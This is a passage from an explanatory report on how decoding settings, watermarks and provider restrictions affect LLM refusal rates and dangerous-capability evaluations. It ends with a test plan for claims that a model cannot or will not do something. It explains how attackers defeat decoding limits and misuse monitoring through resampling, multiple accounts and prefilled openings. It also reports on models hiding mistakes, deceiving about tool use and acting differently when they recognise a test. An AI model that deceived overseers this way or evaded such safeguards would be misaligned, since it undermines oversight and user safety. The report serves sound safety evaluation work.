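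The forecasts assume that future users will send the same kinds of prompt as the test contains. This assumption would fail if people adapted their requests to the model's replies. The forecasts also depend on the sampler. In the example of a single deciding token, a new temperature would divide every exponent by *T*, so an evaluator could easily convert the forecast. Real failures depend on many tokens, so a forecast for a different temperature or truncation rule needs new measurements.

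### Keeping greedy refusals at high temperatures

An operator who wants varied text can have the model decide whether to refuse before any sampling begins. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, do this as follows:

1. The model starts its answer with greedy decoding, and the software compares the opening with a list of typical refusals.
2. If the opening stops matching the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
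3. If the opening still matches when the greedy answer is complete, the user receives that answer.

The discarded opening doesn't influence the new answer, so prompts that the model doesn't refuse get exactly the same distribution of answers as they would without the check.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, and the new method preserved 98.3%. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts received at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten ordinary samples, compared with between 1.5% and 11.9% under the new method.

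Ordinary sampling lost 8.1% of refusals per sample. If every prompt were equally likely to lose its refusal, 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten samples. The observed shares are well below this, partly because some lost refusals were replaced by incoherent text, but probably also because the failures cluster on borderline prompts, as the flips did in Larsen's data.

The check adds 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts the model answers. Writing a complete greedy answer first would nearly double that time. Separate classifiers that screen the prompts preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one benchmark they triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of the prompts the model would have answered, which removed the variety the operator wanted.

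Most of the remaining failures came from refusals with unusual wording. The list missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, although the model refused about four fifths of those prompts again when it sampled. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals were more uniform, and the list missed only 2.5%.

This method largely preserves refusals from a greedy test when the system samples at a high temperature. It also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, and it doesn't help with harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding. Some new failures remain because the gate allows ordinary sampling when the greedy answer is harmless but not a refusal. For such prompts, between 0.7% and 1.4% of ordinary samples at a temperature of 2 were harmful.

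### The missing tests on frontier models

None of these studies compares how often a current frontier model refuses under different decoding settings. Nearly all of them use small or medium-sized open models. Jones and colleagues tested Claude models, but the models were from 2024 and were tested at a single temperature. Model size alone gives little basis for extrapolating to frontier models. In Howard and colleagues' tests on the hardest benchmark, the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept 84% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding when the temperature was raised to 2, while the smaller Gemma 4 12B kept 95%.

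Outsiders often cannot compare a model's refusals across decoding settings. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that users cannot set temperature, top-p or top-k for Claude Opus 5. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which collected 62,808 responses from six frontier models, reports that users can't control GPT-5.2's temperature either. That study set the temperature to 0 where possible and varied the software around the models instead.

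Two other studies of frontier models are related, but neither shows whether refusals measured under one decoding setting hold under another. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found that Claude models behaved consistently across 87–89% of paraphrased requests and GPT-5.2 across 75%, but this measures sensitivity to wording. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of one rare behaviour, excessively long output, in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used greedy decoding throughout, so all the variation came from the prompts.

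A frontier system's refusals may come from a separate classifier rather than the model that writes the text. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that a safety classifier for Claude Opus 5 refused all 27 reasoning questions in a pilot run. If a classifier decides from the prompt alone, the main model's temperature does not affect its decision. Refusal rates for such a system could therefore be more stable than those of the open models, but this is a guess until someone publishes the measurements.

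The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, in 20 categories that included forbidden content and deception about tool use. In 60 comparisons across three GPT-5-series models, the forecasts correlated with the later rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

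The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, which removed any difference in the prompts. Most of the largest errors remained. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, and they have since corrected the difference.

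If they are right, a difference in how the same model generated its text distorted some measured rates more than a change in what users asked did. But a sampling pipeline includes more than temperature and truncation, and they did not vary those settings one at a time. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For more common failures, OpenAI or any other developer could run the missing comparison by replaying the same conversations under both the test and production samplers.

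## Dangerous-capability tests and the settings of released systems

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to claim that it cannot carry out a cyberattack, or that it will not cover up its own mistakes when it works for ordinary users. Evaluators need to test the first claim with decoding settings an attacker could choose, and the second with the settings the product uses. Even a well-run test may support neither claim if it uses other settings.

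### What "cannot" and "will not" require

The argument for separate tests has four premises:

1. A test measures a model only under the settings that the evaluator used.
2. "The model cannot do this" is a claim about every regime that a user could reach, so one success in any of them refutes it.
3. A person who wants the dangerous result will look for the regime that produces it.
4. "The model will not do this" is a claim about how often something happens in use, so it concerns the deployed regime and others that the provider might easily switch to.

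Let *S(r)* be the chance of the dangerous result in regime *r*, *U* the set of regimes that users can reach, *r* with index 0 the deployed regime and ε the highest acceptable chance. The two claims are then

$$ \text{cannot: } \max_{r\in U} S(r)<\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{will not: } S(r)<\varepsilon \text{ for } r \text{ near } r_0 $$

If developers can buy access to a model with a hundred times the token budget of its chat app, a hundred failures in the app are weak evidence that the model cannot do a task. A harmful answer at a temperature of 2 does not show that a product that always runs at a temperature of 1 will give one.

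Testing the first claim requires the most permissive regime, which is easy to identify for some settings. Allowing more attempts cannot lower the chance of at least one success, and raising a token cap that the model doesn't know about cannot lower it either. Temperature has no permissive end, since some models do better near zero and others at 0.6 or above. More reasoning usually helps, but agents sometimes replace a good answer with a worse one. For these settings, evaluators have to try several values and keep the best. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, so they should rerun the best setting with fresh samples.

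Tests under the most permissive settings also need a limit on the number of attempts, because with unlimited attempts even a model that picks tokens at random would eventually produce any output. A sensible limit is the number of attempts a realistic attacker could pay for and check.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Whether a model complies with a determined attacker is a question about its tendencies, but testing only the default settings is not enough, because the attacker chooses the settings. Who controls the settings in the situation a claim describes therefore matters more than whether the claim says "cannot" or "will not". When an agent might delete a customer's files by itself, the provider or the customer's software mostly controls the settings. In deliberate misuse, the attacker controls them, within whatever limits the provider enforces.

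If the weights are public, nobody enforces limits on decoding. Users can run their own sampler, remove a mask or watermark, steer the model and generate as many answers as they can afford. They can also retrain it. A decoding limit gives no assurance about such a model, however well it works on the developer's servers.

### Decoding limits as a safety measure

The provider of a closed model could try to reduce misuse by fixing the sampler or capping the amount of reasoning. Suppose this lowers the success rate of a single attempt at a dangerous task from 20% to 2%. An attacker would then have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, compared with 89% in ten attempts without the restriction. Cutting a small success rate to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. At 10 dollars per attempt, roughly the average cost of AISI's hacking runs with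 a limit of 50 million tokens, the total rises from 100 dollars to 1,000.

That may deter a casual attacker, but the limit is badly targeted. If it affects legitimate tasks in the same way, an honest user who tries each task once will succeed only a tenth as often, while the attacker mostly loses the money spent on extra attempts.

Resampling does not always recover a capability that a decoding limit removes. Many short attempts may never complete a task that needs one long run, although a user who can save partial results may be able to continue in a new request. Resampling also helps an attacker much less if they cannot tell which of a hundred answers is correct. Decoding limits may therefore protect better against some misuse in biology, where checking an answer can take laboratory work, than against hacking, where an attacker can often run a program and see at once whether it worked.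 Resampling could not get around a mask that removed every dangerous answer, but such a mask would be hard to build because masks act on tokens and the same instructions can be written in countless ways.

Limits are more useful when the provider also watches for misuse. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and, independently, leads the provider to close the account with probability *d*. The chance of a success by the time the account closes is

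$$ \frac{s}{s+d-sd} $$

If *d* is 10%, lowering *s* from 20% to 2% reduces this chance from 71% to 17%. An attacker with ten separate accounts can raise it to 84%, so the provider also has to recognise accounts that belong together. Resellers make this harder because many customers share one account. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a partial remedy from October 2026. Resellers can tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, and Anthropic can then restrict only that customer.

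### What users can still set

The largest providers have been withdrawing the standard sampling settings. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* calls temperature, top-p and top-k deprecated and tells developers to remove them from their code. It doesn't state whether a request that still includes them fails or runs at the defaults. If the service ignores the settings, an evaluator who compares temperatures 0 and 1 would be comparing the default with itself, and temperature would appear to have no effect. Sending one open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0 would help detect this, because if the setting is ignored, the answers should vary about as much as they do at 1.

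Setting temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on newer Anthropic models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. In the larger Opus series, this restriction seems to have started with Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that unusual sampling settings can weaken the watermark in Opus 4.6 and earlier, but gives no such warning for Opus 4.7 or any later Opus model. That fits the earlier finding that users cannot set these values for Opus 5. Users also could not set GPT-5.2's temperature, but this does not show whether OpenAI's newer models allow it.

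Users have also lost some control over how an answer begins. Developers could once write the first words of a model's answer and have the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Google tells developers to remove prefilled turns for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and prefilling can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Wang and Zhou's experiment with Nicolas Cage's birth year depended on this kind of control. Neither attackers nor outside evaluators can now make these models begin with "Sure, here are the steps", so evaluators cannot measure what would follow.

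Providers increasingly offer control over the amount of reasoning instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three thinking levels, with medium as the default. Claude Opus 5.5 lets users choose an effort level but not turn thinking off, which Opus 5 allowed at high effort or below. The default effort also fell from high to medium, so an evaluator who reruns an old script without specifying the effort would compare Opus 5 at high with Opus 5.5 at medium. Opus 5.5 also tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, so it is safer to record the tokens used in each run than to rely on matching effort levels.

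Opus 5.5 no longer lets developers force the model to call a tool, but they can still constrain decoding by requiring output that follows a JSON schema. A schema with fields for a list of steps may leave the model no natural place to refuse. Evaluators should therefore include such schemas in refusal tests, even when users can't change the temperature.

Fixed settings reduce the number of combinations an evaluator has to test. With four temperatures, three values of top-p and five effort levels, there would be 60 combinations, but fixing temperature and top-p leaves five. If no user can reach the other 55, they are irrelevant to misuse through the provider's service. But outsiders can no longer repeat Larsen's comparison of refusals at four temperatures on these models, or check whether a provider's fixed setting makes rare failures more common. The developer can still run both tests. If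 someone stole the weights, they could use the untested combinations immediately.

Independent checks are also harder when developers retire the models. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it used in its steering experiments on test recognition, for retirement from its developer interface on 30 November 2026. A Google staff member wrote in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash would go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 1 December. A script written to test Gemini 2.5 Flash would then test Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead.

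On balance, fixed settings make claims about misuse easier to support, as long as the weights stay secret. But they make claims about the model itself depend more on the developer's own tests, unless the developer gives outside evaluators access to the settings it withholds from customers.

### Watermarks in apps and developer interfaces

Watermarks are now part of the settings of released systems because Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. According to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially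 change the user's input are exempt.

About 190 organisations had signed a code of practice on marking by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but the law requires marking, and companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply. Marking only has to be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible. EU-wide technical standards are still being prepared, which helps explain why providers have made different choices.

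OpenAI watermarks text from its developer interface (API) only if the customer asks for it. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex would start watermarking text for EU users over the following weeks (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Anthropic watermarks text from supported models worldwide, in its own products, through its API and on other companies' cloud platforms. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

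A Google staff member first wrote on the forum that Gemini's API does not watermark text, then corrected this to say that it does. Google does not publish when watermarking began for each model. SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking* describes an invisible watermark on the Grok models' API text that a team's administrators can turn off.

| Provider | Text from the API | Can an evaluator change this? |
|---|---|---|
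| OpenAI | Unmarked by default | Yes, by opting in, for selected models |
| Anthropic | Marked on supported models | No switch described, but older models may lose the mark at unusual sampling settings |
| Google | Marked, according to staff | No request setting described |
| SpaceXSI | Marked by default | Yes, by opting out |

Of these four, only OpenAI watermarks text from its app but not its API by default, and only for users in the EU. An evaluator who tests through OpenAI's API should therefore opt in to the watermark before drawing conclusions about ChatGPT in the EU. Outsiders can also use this setting to send the same harmful and harmless prompts with and without the watermark and compare refusals, an experiment that has been missing for frontier models. The results might not apply exactly to ChatGPT if the API uses a different key or watermark strength.

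Anthropic's customers have a different problem, because the decoding regime can change while the model's name and weights stay the same. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries the watermark. API tests from before the watermark was introduced were run on unmarked text. Users can still set the temperature on Sonnet 4.6, but changing it may remove the watermark. Outputs at temperatures 0 and 1 on that model could therefore differ in watermarking as well as temperature.

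These differences may have little effect on the results. Anthropic says its version of SynthID-Text changes only the source of randomness. This distortion-free design did little harm in earlier tests, and Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal testing. However, its explanation does not give the number of candidates per match, which the harm in the medical study depended on. OpenAI's watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages with a target of 1% false alarms, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The worst losses in the medical study came from settings strong enough to catch 99%, so OpenAI may have chosen a weaker setting, though the length and predictability of the text also affect detection.

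Outsiders have few ways to check whether a test response is watermarked. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access to OpenAI's detector, and Anthropic's is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers. Google has no public detector for text from its API. An evaluator without access to a detector should at least record the date, the model's exact name and the interface used.

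### Official guidance and published test settings

A separate EU code, for general-purpose AI models, calls for both kinds of test in its chapter on safety and security. Developers who sign the chapter agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything a model can do. The chapter suggests adjusting the computing budget, the tools and the surrounding software, and retraining the model. Elicitation should at least match what the relevant attackers could manage, as the "cannot" claim requires, and also match the expected context of use, as the "will not" claim requires. The chapter does not prescribe a temperature or a number of attempts, so two developers could both follow it and produce results that are hard to compare.

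The Commission's AI Office also wants evidence from after release. It told signatories in July that information about a model's use and behaviour complements tests before deployment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Monitoring can catch a mismatch between the samplers used in testing and production, as OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with later rates did, but only after users have encountered the failures.

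In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It starts with defining the evaluation's objective, then covers running the test and reporting the results. This order makes sense here because an evaluator has to decide which claim to test before choosing between permissive settings and the deployed ones. The guidance covers benchmarks that software can run and score, so it is less useful for testing against an attacker who adapts to each answer.

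Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, and readers need to know the settings to interpret the results. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 lists a temperature of 0 for its honeypot tests, so the 0% result covers only greedy answers. As cheema objected, the later Mythos 5.2 card gives little information about how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

For a dangerous-capability test, the number of attempts is as important as the score, because a score of 0% reported alone could mean one failed attempt or a hundred. Readers also need to know the effort level, the token budget and how the evaluators identified a success.

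They also need to know whether safeguards were active. When a safety classifier declines a request to Claude Opus 5.5, the response includes a refusal code and names the policy area. An evaluator who scored these refusals as failures would mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. Customers can also have another model answer declined requests automatically, and an evaluator who left this setting on might measure the wrong model.

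### A test plan for one model in two regimes

Suppose a developer offers a model through a chat app and an API but keeps its weights secret. The chat app uses medium effort, gives one answer of at most 32,000 tokens and watermarks its text. The API allows any effort level and up to 50 million tokens per task, and does not watermark text by default. The developer fixes the temperature in both and screens requests with a classifier. The developer wants to claim that the model cannot complete any of 20 hacking tasks and that it will not hide its own mistakes from ordinary users.

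| | "Cannot complete the attack" | "Will not hide mistakes" |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | The API at its most permissive | The app and the API at their defaults, plus close variants |
| Refusals and classifier | Removed, in case attackers get round them | As released |
| Effort | High and above | Medium, with low and high as variants |
| Tokens per task | 50 million | As released |
| Watermark | Off | On in the app, off in the API |
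| Prompts | The 20 hacking tasks | Realistic work in which mistakes occur |

For the first claim, the evaluators attempt each task 20 times at each of three effort levels, for 1,200 runs in all. A single success refutes the claim. If every run fails, they do more runs at the level where the agent got furthest.

How many more they need depends on how often an attacker could try. Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with *k* attempts at a task has at most a probability *q* of succeeding. The evaluators then need *n* failures and no success, where

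$$ n \ge k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} $$

For *q* = 10%, evaluators need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. Against an attacker with ten attempts, that is 285 runs per task, or 5,700 for all 20 tasks. At 10 dollars a run, the two stages cost about 69,000 dollars. If the evaluators made only ten attempts per task, all ten could fail even though an attacker's next ten attempts had a 95% chance of at least one success.

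For the second claim, suppose the developer accepts one hidden mistake in 10,000 conversations. The evaluators replay 30,000 conversations in the app's exact configuration, including the production watermark key, and 30,000 with the API's defaults. If they find no hidden mistakes, they can rule out a higher rate in either setting with 95% confidence. They also replay 3,000 conversations for each of four variants: low effort, high effort, the app without its watermark, and the API with a JSON schema. With these smaller sets, they can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, but they would probably notice a change large enough to need a full test.

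Now suppose the model completes one of the hacking tasks at maximum effort and none at medium. The developer cannot use the app's settings to defend its claim that the model cannot complete them, because anyone with API access can choose maximum effort. It could cap the effort in the API and repeat the first test under the cap, allowing for the extra attempts that attackers could make with the tokens they save. Or it could drop the claim and rely on the classifier, after testing whether skilled people can bypass it through the API.

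If the developer later publishes the weights, the cap and the classifier no longer protect against misuse. The runs with refusals removed would still be informative, but the evaluators would also have to test larger budgets, other samplers and retraining before the developer could again claim that the model cannot complete the attacks.
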